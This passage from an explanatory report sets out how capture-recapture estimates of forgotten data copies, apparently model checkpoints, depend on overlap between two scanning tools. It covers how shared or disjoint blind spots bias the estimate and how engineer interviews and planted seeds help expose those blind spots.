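The calculation needs the number of copies that only one tool found, the number that only the other found, and the number that both found, which here are 16, 6 and 24. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains the use of these counts for two inspectors checking products for faults. Somebody has to check that each finding is a real forgotten copy and match the findings that refer to the same one. If the tools describe the same location differently and nobody notices the match, the count for both will be too low and the estimate too high.

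The method assumes that finding a copy with one tool doesn't make the other tool more or less likely to find it. This assumption often fails because two scanners have the same blind spots. Suppose another 20 copies are on orphaned snapshots that neither tool can open. The counts stay at 40, 30 and 24, so the formula still gives 50, but the real total is 70. The developer would expect to find four more copies when there are 24.

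Copies that are easy for both tools to find cause the same error. They increase the overlap, which makes each tool look more thorough than it is. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) simulated this with three samples, two of which tended to include the same individuals. The method estimated that the samples had captured 95.4% of the population, but the true figure was 87.5%, so it put the missing share at 4.6% instead of 12.5%.

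Tools can also overlap less than chance would predict. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) calls this negative dependence and distinguishes it from positive dependence, which occurs when tools tend to miss the same copies. If one tool scans mostly buckets and the other mostly disks, few copies will be on both lists and the estimate may be far too high. If no copies are on both lists, the formula divides by zero. This would have happened in Grünewald and Schurbert's test, where Macie and Google each found a different one of the three data sets.

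Two DSPM products are more likely to share blind spots than two unrelated methods, because many products skip the same file types and kinds of storage. A developer that compares two of them should so treat the estimate of missed copies as a probable minimum. It would do better to compare a DSPM tool with a method that fails for different reasons, such as asking engineers where they have copied checkpoints. Engineers may remember a snapshot that no scanner can open, and a scanner may still find a copy if the person who made it has left the company.

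Seeds can reveal some of the blind spots that distort the estimate. If both methods miss every seed planted on snapshots, the estimate can't include real copies on snapshots, and the developer has to search for those copies separately.
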